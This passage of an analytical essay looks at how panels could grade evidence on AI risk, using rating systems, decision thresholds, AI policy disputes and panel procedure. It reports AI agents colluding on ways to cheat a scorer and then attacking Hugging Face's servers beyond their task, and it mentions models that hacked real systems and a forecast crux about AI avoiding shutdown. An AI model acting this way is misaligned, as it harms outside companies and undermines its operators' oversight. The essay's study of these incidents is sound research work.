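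METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most of the messages were about ways to cheat. The agents had worked out the answers within hours, but their recorded reasoning shows they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

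The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They reached internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. Of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90 percent joined the attack and a few declined. In the reasoning METR read, agents that joined acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

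The evidence for these basic facts is strong. On 16 July, Hugging Face described an attack by autonomous agents. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. METR then examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol because the records were so long. That model had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also kept them from examining whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, which is the most important question for the panel's claim.

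### A documented harm or a test result?

The break-in is better entered only as a documented harm, with a note that OpenAI was running the agents under reduced safeguards. An engineer might enter it as a test result because it happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure whether agents could exploit a given piece of software, not whether they would attack an outside company. The evaluation had no control condition for that behaviour, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

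A later experiment belongs under test results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation the company built after the incident to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, so the conditions of the July evaluation mattered a great deal.

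Still, even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a developer runs many agents. If the rate fell from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, about ten of 20,000 agents would still attack something, and they might share what they found, as the agents did in July. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But it improved its monitors using lessons from the break-in, so they may do less well on a new kind of attack.

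Models from developers other than OpenAI have shown the same behaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in the UK AI Security Institute's test. These cases fit the argument that agents will seek power, but that argument's premises about severe harm still have little support.

| Stream | Grade for "AI agents could cause severe harm outside their operators' control" | Main reason |
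|---|---|---|
| Documented harms | Strong for acting outside control, weak for severe harm | The agents attacked a real company, but did limited damage |
| Test results | Strong for exceeding a task, weak for severe harm | Behaviour depends heavily on safeguards and instructions |
| Forward-looking arguments | Weak | Nobody has tested the premises about severe harm |

The break-in may also appear in the profile for cyberattacks, because each profile supports a separate claim. A panel that later combined the two findings would have to account for the evidence they share.

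### What each rule concludes

In a table like IARC's, evidence from documented cyberattacks takes the place of human studies, and it is "limited" because a role for AI is credible but unproven. Evidence from tests takes the place of animal studies, and it is "sufficient" because independent testers have seen models carry out attacks in simulation. Together, these ratings lead to the finding that AI *probably* increases the harm from cyberattacks.

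For loss of control, the evidence from documented harms is again "limited", but the evidence from tests falls short of "sufficient". Models exceeded their tasks but did nothing close to $1 billion of damage, even in simulation. This is more like finding benign tumours in rats than malignant ones. The finding is therefore that agents could *possibly* cause severe harm.

A GRADE-style rating gives both claims *low* certainty. Evidence from tests of hacking skill starts at high and loses one level because the tests measure successful attacks instead of damage, and another because they rarely include good defences. Evidence from documented harms rates even lower, because accounts of AI's role in the largest case conflict and several come from interested parties.

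For loss of control, the evidence from the break-in starts at low, like any observational evidence. It gains two levels because the attack would not have happened without the agents. It then loses one level because the damage was small and another because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, which returns it to low. The tests lose two levels for the same reasons and also end at low. The panel gives each claim the rating of its best evidence stream, so weaker streams do not lower it.

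An official could therefore read in one assessment that AI "probably" makes cyberattacks worse and in another that the certainty is "low", although both panels had the same evidence. This has happened with red meat, which IARC classified as probably carcinogenic in 2015. In 2019, an international panel using GRADE rated the certainty of the evidence on red meat and cancer as low or very low. IARC rates animal tests as evidence about animals, then uses a table to reach a conclusion about people. Panels using GRADE lower their rating of the evidence itself when it comes from animals rather than people.

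The numbers for Bayesian updating are only illustrative. Each claim starts with a probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratios are 3 for documented harms, 4 for tests and 2 for the argument. The argument's ratio is for the evidence from a prediction that has come true, for example that agents would take access nobody had given them.

If the streams are independent: 1/19 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24/19, or about 56 percent

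If the argument adds nothing to the tests: 1/19 × 3 × 4 × 1 = 12/19, or about 39 percent

Whether the claim is more likely than not thus depends on a single judgement about overlap. The lower figure is better here, because the prediction came true in the tests, which the panel has already counted. If the panel also counted the Hugging Face break-in a second time, as a test with a ratio of 3, the 39 percent would rise to 65 percent without any new evidence. The starting probability matters even more. With the same evidence, a member who began at 1 percent would end at 11 percent, and one who began at 20 percent would end at 75 percent.

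### The judgements that change the findings

Under all three rules, neither claim is established and neither should be dismissed. For each claim, resolving one disputed fact could change the finding. The dispute about cyberattacks is over whether AI made any real difference in the recorded attacks. The dispute about loss of control is over why the agents did so little damage at Hugging Face. They may have been unable to do more, or they may have had no reason to, because they were looking for information about a scorer. If they could have done severe damage with the access they had, the break-in is much stronger evidence for the loss-of-control claim.

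| Rule | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, if AI made no difference in recorded cases | Loss of control | Loss of control, if the agents could have done severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC-style table | Probable | Possible | Possible | Established |
| GRADE-style rating | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Bayesian updating (illustrative) | 39% | 17% | 39% | 72% |

The 17 percent comes from lowering the ratio for documented harms from 3 to 1, and the 72 percent from raising it to 12.

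The argument over Binance matters a lot under the IARC-style table but doesn't affect the GRADE-style rating, which is based on the tests. A panel using GRADE would learn more from trials against well-defended networks than from further argument about the theft. The question about Hugging Face matters under every rule, so it deserves the most effort. Investigators could run similar agents in a sealed simulation where serious damage is possible and see whether the agents stop.

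Members who prefer different rules can still sign a common text if it keeps the streams apart and makes no claim to a single probability. A social scientist would want it to say that nobody has documented severe harm from loss of control. An engineer would want the test conditions included, and a researcher on catastrophic risk would want it to say that limited damage so far does not show that agents are safe. The finding could read:

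AI has made parts of a cyberattack easier. Tests strongly support this for exploiting known flaws, but they do not show how often attacks on well-defended systems would succeed. Recorded cases show that attackers use AI, but not how much harm it has added, and the Binance theft does not settle that question. The argument that attackers will outpace defenders is plausible but untested. The second risk is losing control of AI agents. In July 2026, agents attacked an outside company without their operator's permission. The harm was documented but not severe, and it happened under reduced safeguards. Tests show that other models also exceed their tasks in some conditions. Neither the incident nor the tests show whether agents could cause $1 billion of damage, and the arguments that they could do so depend on untested premises. We do not take the limited damage so far as evidence that agents will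 remain under control.

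## Deciding how much evidence is enough

The same finding can be enough evidence for one policy but not for another. Suppose one official is deciding whether developers must keep records of what their AI agents do, and another is deciding whether to ban agents that can write and run code. Both accept that agents have attacked a company without permission and that nobody knows whether they could cause $1 billion of damage. The first official could reasonably act on that, because keeping records would burden developers little. The second would probably want more evidence, because a ban would take a useful tool away from millions of people.

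A panel should write its finding before it discusses what to do about it. Otherwise, members will be tempted to underrate the evidence if they oppose a ban, or overrate it if they want one. The panel should justify the threshold for action separately, and can set a different one for each measure under discussion.

### Inductive risk

Keeping values out of the finding altogether is hard. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner thought that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People would want to be far more confident that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in such a decision inductive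 risk.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to people who know the consequences. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain does not need to know whether the listener is planning a picnic or pouring concrete. There is also a democratic case for this division of labour, since voters can remove a minister who weighs the consequences badly but cannot remove a panel of experts.

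Rudner had anticipated this objection, and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 30 percent. Heather Douglas made a stronger reply in 2000, using research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. The last group, commissioned by the paper industry, found the fewest cancers. Counting borderline growths as cancerous can lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out can mean missing a danger. A minister who receives only the final probability cannot undo the pathologists' choice. Testers of AI systems make similar choices when they decide whether an ambiguous transcript shows a model deceiving its user.

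Panels also tend to report grades instead of probabilities, so somebody has to decide where "moderate" ends and "strong" begins. Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientists who translate their beliefs into such categories for policymakers cannot avoid judging which way it is safer to round.

Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence people demand but may never count as evidence, so a panel can't accept a claim just because it is convenient. A panel can also make its choices visible by counting borderline cases both ways and publishing both results. If the finding is the same either way, Jeffrey's division of labour works well enough, but if it changes, officials need to know that before they decide.

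### A rule for when to act

Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for decisions such as whether to protect an orchard from frost. Suppose protection costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, which would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Protection is worth buying when the expected loss is greater than the cost:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, a government should act when the probability of the loss exceeds 1 percent. If the measure would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 2 percent ($1 billion divided by $50 billion). It can therefore be sensible to guard against a loss that will probably never happen, as people do when they fit smoke alarms.

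The rule is useful to a divided panel because its members only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Suppose their estimates of the probability of a $100 billion loss range from 0.5 to 20 percent, and they are considering three measures with the invented costs below.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
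| Mandatory incident reports | $20 million | 10% | 0.2% | Every member |
| Outside testing before release | $1 billion | 50% | 2% | Only some members |
| A ban on one class of system | $27 billion | 90% | 30% | No member |

The panel's members disagree only about the testing requirement, so they can stop arguing about the other two. This partly answers the objection that probabilities of extreme AI risks are too unreliable for policy. A rough range can settle a decision, but only if the threshold falls outside that range.

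### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts an action's price but not any other harm the action does. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at a New Jersey army base, the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse, per 100,000 people vaccinated. A panel can add such harm to the cost. If the $1 billion testing requirement also did $4 billion of harm by delaying useful products, its threshold would rise from 2 to 10 percent.

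The rule also assumes that the choice is between acting now and never acting, but a government can often wait and learn more. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it will cost $100 billion unless the government takes a $3 billion measure that would prevent all of it. The threshold is 3 percent, so the rule favours acting now. But suppose a free study would establish within a year whether the danger is real. The government could then wait, and spend the $3 billion only if the study found a danger. If *q* is the chance that a real danger becomes impossible to prevent during that year, then:

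expected cost of waiting = 0.04 × [*q* × $100 billion + (1 − *q*) × $3 billion]

If *q* is 10 percent, waiting costs about $0.5 billion on average, much less than the $3 billion cost of acting now. If *q* is 90 percent, waiting costs about $3.6 billion. Acting now is better only when *q* is above about 74 percent.

Irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights, make *q* large. But regulation can be hard to reverse too, because laws create agencies and businesses that depend on them. An expiry date therefore makes early regulation easier to justify. The study also has to be able to change the decision. People who ask for more research should be able to name a result that would persuade them to act, since otherwise they are only asking for delay.

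The rule gives strange results when the assumed loss is enormous. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $1 billion measure that prevented this loss would be worthwhile even if the probability of the loss were only one in 80 million, and counting future generations would lower the threshold further. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in 80 million from one in 80 billion. The same arithmetic could also justify opposite policies, because someone could claim either that pausing AI might prevent extinction or that it might delay a technology that would. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary thief who gets a victim's wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

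A panel can guard against Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm seems to justify almost any measure, by requiring at least some independent support for two claims, that the danger exists and that the measure would reduce it. It can also compare the measure with other uses of the money. Small probabilities can still be well supported. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours, and engineers can support such figures with data on how often components fail. An estimate of several percent for an AI catastrophe is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging, even if its support is weak.

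Finally, the rule adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. If a developer pays for a safety measure but other people would suffer most of the loss, the developer has an incentive to set its evidence threshold too high.

### The veto of SB 1047

The best-known dispute over such a threshold concerns SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to turn off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

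When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (Newsom, 2024). But he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not asking for documented harm. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even for basic tasks. In terms of the cost-loss rule, he had more doubt about how much of the loss the bill would prevent than about the probability of a loss.

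Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied that it lacked an empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he added that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

Some opponents of regulation have demanded more evidence than Newsom did. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several examples. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a technology investor, opposed any new kind of regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risk. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, said there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Helberg's objection should worry people who focus on present harms, because it shows that opponents can demand more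 evidence of those too.

An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, suggested if-then commitments as a compromise. A developer or government agrees in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to stop determined users from getting that advice and protect the model's weights from theft. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away can sign the same commitment as someone who expects it next year, because the protections are required only if the capability appears.

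This removes the need to agree on a forecast, but the parties still have to agree on which test would show the capability and how sure they must be of its result. Legislation could also come late. *Transformer* warned that if legislators began only when a model crossed a line, passing a law might take another two years. The article argued instead for laws that make companies write and keep such commitments without dictating their content, and described SB 1047 as one.

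### The tobacco and fossil fuel comparisons

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from a 1990 paper, the physicist Fred Singer calls climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues about SB 1047.

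The California report on AI policy, by Bommasani and colleagues, gives the history in more detail. By 1954, an American Cancer Society study had found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they funded organisations that would call for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Energy companies behaved similarly. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise the seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty.

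These cases show that a company that controls the evidence should not also decide when there is enough of it. They do less to show that demanding strong evidence is a mistake. By 1965 the case against smoking was strong, and the US Surgeon General had endorsed it the year before. An honest reader could have applied the doctor's standard and still supported regulating cigarettes. The evidence for an AI catastrophe is much weaker. Climate change is a better comparison because scientists predicted the damage before anyone could detect it, though their theories were better tested than any about advanced AI.

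The examples are also one-sided, since the warning turned out to be right in both. Anyone choosing a threshold should consider false alarms as well, such as the 1976 flu campaign. And an argument is not false just because tobacco companies used it. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they are not suggesting AI companies share the motives of the companies in their case studies.

The British government's Stern Review of 2006 estimated that reducing greenhouse gas emissions would cost about 1 percent of world output a year, while inaction would cost at least 5 percent and perhaps 20. If action prevented the whole loss, it would be worthwhile when the probability of a 5 percent loss was above 20 percent, or when the probability of a 20 percent loss was above 5 percent. Other economists disputed how much weight Stern gave to future generations. Their objection was partly about values,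 so better climate data could not have settled it.

### Why waiting may not produce the evidence

People who prefer to wait usually assume that evidence will accumulate while they do. Casper and colleagues doubt this, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

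They also cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986 after nine successful flights. By the same calculation that applies to AI tests without a failure, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. But engineers had also seen damage to the rocket seals after earlier shuttle flights, and they argued against the launch. Managers ignored this evidence and overruled them, so more data would not have helped.

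Casper and colleagues think the amount of evidence needed depends on what a regulation does. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner. The cost-loss rule supports this view, because process rules usually cost less and produce information that improves later decisions.

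They propose 15 goals for such rules. The table groups them by the evidence they would produce.

| Evidence produced | Goals |
|---|---|
| Independent research and tests | Government AI institutes; outside risk assessments |
| Facts about what companies are building | Registration of models; basic specifications; records of computing power |
| Developers' own accounts of risk | Internal risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security; shutdown procedures |
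| Records of use and harm | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Checks on whether the accounts are true | Access to documents for the public and regulators; comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |

By the researchers' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals as of February 2025, and the United States and the United Kingdom had fully adopted one each. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.

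Companies might object that these rules are burdensome, or that the information could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to follow some of the most demanding rules, and that if the information persuades a legislature to go further, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. The second reply is better than the first, since a rule that is easy for OpenAI may still be hard for a company with twenty employees.

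They are too quick to assume that process rules have almost no other drawbacks. The first American tobacco regulation was also an information requirement, a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues report that companies lobbied for this line in place of stronger warnings, and that weak federal rules overrode tougher state efforts. A disclosure law can therefore take the place of the stronger measures it was supposed to inform. Legislators could reduce that danger by deciding in advance what they will do if the disclosures reveal a serious problem.

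### Where the two sides agree

Some people who call for evidence-based policy do not oppose regulation. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised their proposals as too vague, and pointed out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not list. A note added later said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

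The two groups agree more than this exchange suggests. The California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, accepts predictions as evidence and recommends many of the measures on the list of 15. It recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices and tests. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers averaged only 15 percent on disclosing the effects of their models after release. The report also recommends legal protection for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often prohibit the testing that would reveal a flaw.

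The report's most detailed proposal is a government system for reporting harm after release. Its designers would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file one and who may read it. Aviation offers a model for the last two choices. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator, so a pilot can admit a mistake without reporting it directly to the agency that enforces the rules.

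Both groups therefore want governments to require evidence now, and both accept that costly restrictions need stronger evidence than disclosure requirements do. Newsom's position was compatible with this: in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The two groups still disagree about what governments should do if a danger grows faster than the evidence about it.

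Evidence must also be useful to officials as well as credible. If a sound study showed that chatbots help novices with biology, a government still wouldn't know whether to restrict the chatbots or make laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. Screening would protect people from attackers who never used AI, so it could be worthwhile even if AI's marginal risk is small. A study comparing the two measures would be more useful for that decision than a more precise estimate of the chatbots' effect.

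### Anthropic's decision to act on a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, and the company can meet it before observing the required speedup. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), to meet it the company must "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

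Expectations are included because the measurements arrive late. A benchmark score reflects research that has already happened, so a company that waits for the scores will apply its safeguards after the acceleration has begun. In a filing to investors on 2 November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

The evidence was very close to the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. After reading METR's November assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

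This is a clear case of inductive risk. The range around METR's estimate of a doubling, which Mowshowitz gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, was too wide to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Someone had to decide whether it would be worse to strengthen safeguards too early or too late. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not by itself meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

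Deciding early was reasonable if a false alarm would do little harm, which may have been the case here. Anthropic's plans at the threshold, as Zinner describes them, include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and testing alignment more systematically. None of these would require Anthropic to slow down, although Chan and Huamani report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to do so in September. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Stopping the training of new models would have been far more disruptive and would have needed a better-supported forecast.

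Outsiders cannot judge how good the forecast was because the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. The company also had METR redact some evidence, including forecasts for future models. A panel that advises governments to act on forecasts should ask for all three details. If Anthropic had published an expected rate and a date, readers could later have checked whether it acted too early or too late.

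## Settling disputes within the panel and checking the result

Anthropic could decide by itself that it had met its own threshold, but a panel has to produce one text even if its members still disagree after grading everything. Somebody therefore needs the authority to settle any remaining disagreement.

### How two AI panels decide

In the *International AI Safety Report*, the writers have that authority. Bengio and colleagues describe a team of more than 30 people who show early drafts to specialists, then send a full draft to advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers act on comments "where appropriate". Governments cannot block a sentence, and neither can Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which all took part in the review. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility.

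This protects findings that a government or company dislikes, but readers cannot see which objections the writers rejected. The report also carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of any particular contributor, including Bengio, so no one person vouches for a disputed sentence. The choice of writers partly makes up for this, because the group included Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, as well as Casper and Bommasani, who had taken different sides over evidence-based policy.

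The team also avoided some disputes by narrowing its scope. After consultation, it limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the United Nations panel would cover the rest. This is a sensible division of labour, but several of the dropped subjects have plentiful documented harms and are well suited to a social scientist's standard of evidence. Someone who read only the 2026 edition might conclude that experts worry less about bias than about loss of control, when in fact the edition did not assess bias.

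The UN's scientific panel relies on consensus instead. Its 40 members first met in March 2026 and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They claim "a broad consensus", but add that no member has to endorse every point. Their mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement, yet that disclaimer does not identify the disputed points or give the number of members who objected.

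The members list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and how much it helps people misuse biology. The list is useful, but neither it nor the executive summary rates the evidence behind each finding. IPCC authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and separately rate agreement among experts as low, medium or high. With similar ratings, readers could tell when members agree that little is known about a subject and when they disagree about a large literature.

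The United Nations panel's discussion of young workers shows why grades would help. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of about 15 percent in exposed American occupations and effects near zero in Denmark, and calls the contrast evidence that AI can have different results under different institutions. But the two studies made different comparisons, and early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. Later in its report, the panel says that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about AI's effects on labour markets. If members had graded the earlier claim, they would probably have noticed the conflict.

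The panel's report promises a "balanced" analysis, defined as evaluating empirical data without undue optimism or pessimism. A researcher on catastrophic risk could object that this definition leaves out arguments about future systems, although the report contains several. A sceptic could object that the report's statement "We are at an inflection point" is not a finding. The members also undertake not to prescribe policy, but they call a UN platform a promising place for talks between governments and AI developers. That is a conclusion that suits a UN body, though they add that the platform would complement existing forums.

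Another doubt is whether funding influences the panel's judgments. Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund supported its work, and the list of members gives their countries but not their employers or research funders. The panel says that members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. That rules out direct orders, but a scientist whose grants come from an AI company would know without being told which findings the company would like. IARC is stricter, and lets experts with a conflict of interest share what they know but not take part in the grading. An AI panel with that rule would lose the votes of some people who know the newest models best. Publishing every member's employer and funders would have no such drawback.

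The two assessments aren't fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel cites that report on the evidence dilemma.

### Writing the rules first and grading separately

Neither panel's way of deciding tells members how to resolve a particular dispute. Medical reviewers have developed some habits that would help.

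One way to settle disputes is to write a protocol before reading the evidence. For an AI panel, it would contain the exact claim, the baseline, the admission rule, a definition of each grade, the rule for combining grades, a cut-off date and the name of whoever decides if members cannot agree. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's study of 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute suggests that such commitments matter. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things about medicine changed over those years, but researchers could also no longer choose their measure of success after seeing the results.

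AI changes fast enough that a protocol can go out of date. A panel that wrote one in January 2026 would not have planned for a break-in by AI agents in July. It could still amend the protocol, as long as it dated the change and gave a reason, so that readers could judge whether the new rule favoured anyone.

Two people from different disciplines should then grade each item without seeing each other's grades. If they discuss it first, the more senior or confident one may settle the matter before the other has formed a view. Each grader writes a sentence or two of reasons, naming the weakness and what would raise the grade. Suppose an engineer and a social scientist both grade the Hugging Face break-in as weak evidence that agents could cause severe harm, the engineer because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and the social scientist because the damage was small. Their grades match, but a second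 break-in under full safeguards would change only the engineer's.

When the grades differ, the two graders can check whether the difference affects the finding. If the panel's rule gives the same result with either grade, the panel can publish both. If not, the graders exchange reasons, and a third member helps them work out whether they disagree about admission, weight or sufficiency. If they still disagree, the panel should publish both grades with the reasons for each. A majority vote would produce a tidier document, but the result would depend mostly on how many people the organisers had invited from each discipline.

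### How often graders agree

The raw rate of agreement flatters a panel, because two people who use the same grade often will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two graders each call 60 percent of items weak, 30 percent moderate and 10 percent strong, and they agree on 70 percent of items. If they had graded at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 46 percent of the time:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

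A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

(0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these graders agree much less than 70 percent suggests.

In a 2005 pilot study of GRADE, the medical rating system, 17 people rated the evidence on 12 questions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.82 across questions. In 2013 Reem Mustafa and colleagues gave 25 raters some training and asked them to rate the evidence for 16 medical outcomes, first by general impression and then by following GRADE's steps. On a similar scale, the reliability of a single pair of raters was about 0.3 for impressions and about 0.7 for GRADE. Because impressions always came first, part of the gain may have come from looking at the evidence twice.

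Reliability rose further with a third or fourth independent rater, but not when pairs talked and submitted a joint rating. This supports grading separately and suggests that discussion is more useful for learning why raters differ than for improving reliability.

A mixed panel should expect lower agreement than Mustafa's raters reached. Those raters were students of health research methods and members of the group that develops GRADE, so they had shared training that engineers and sociologists lack. Even high agreement would not prove that the grades were right, since two people can overlook the same flaw. The panel could have every pair grade the same ten items at the start, publish the kappa, and rewrite any definition that produced a lot of disagreement.

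### An attempt to change minds about AI risk

Graders can also record what observation would change their minds. This is the idea behind adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*).

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this on AI risk over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them domain experts, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group came largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum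 and met in pairs for video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The debate explained little of that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited policymakers' growing attention to AI risk.

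The two groups also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives median answers for six of these questions. For comparison, the groups' starting estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 0.1 and 25 percent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics | Chance of catastrophe if it happens: concerned |
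|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
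| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

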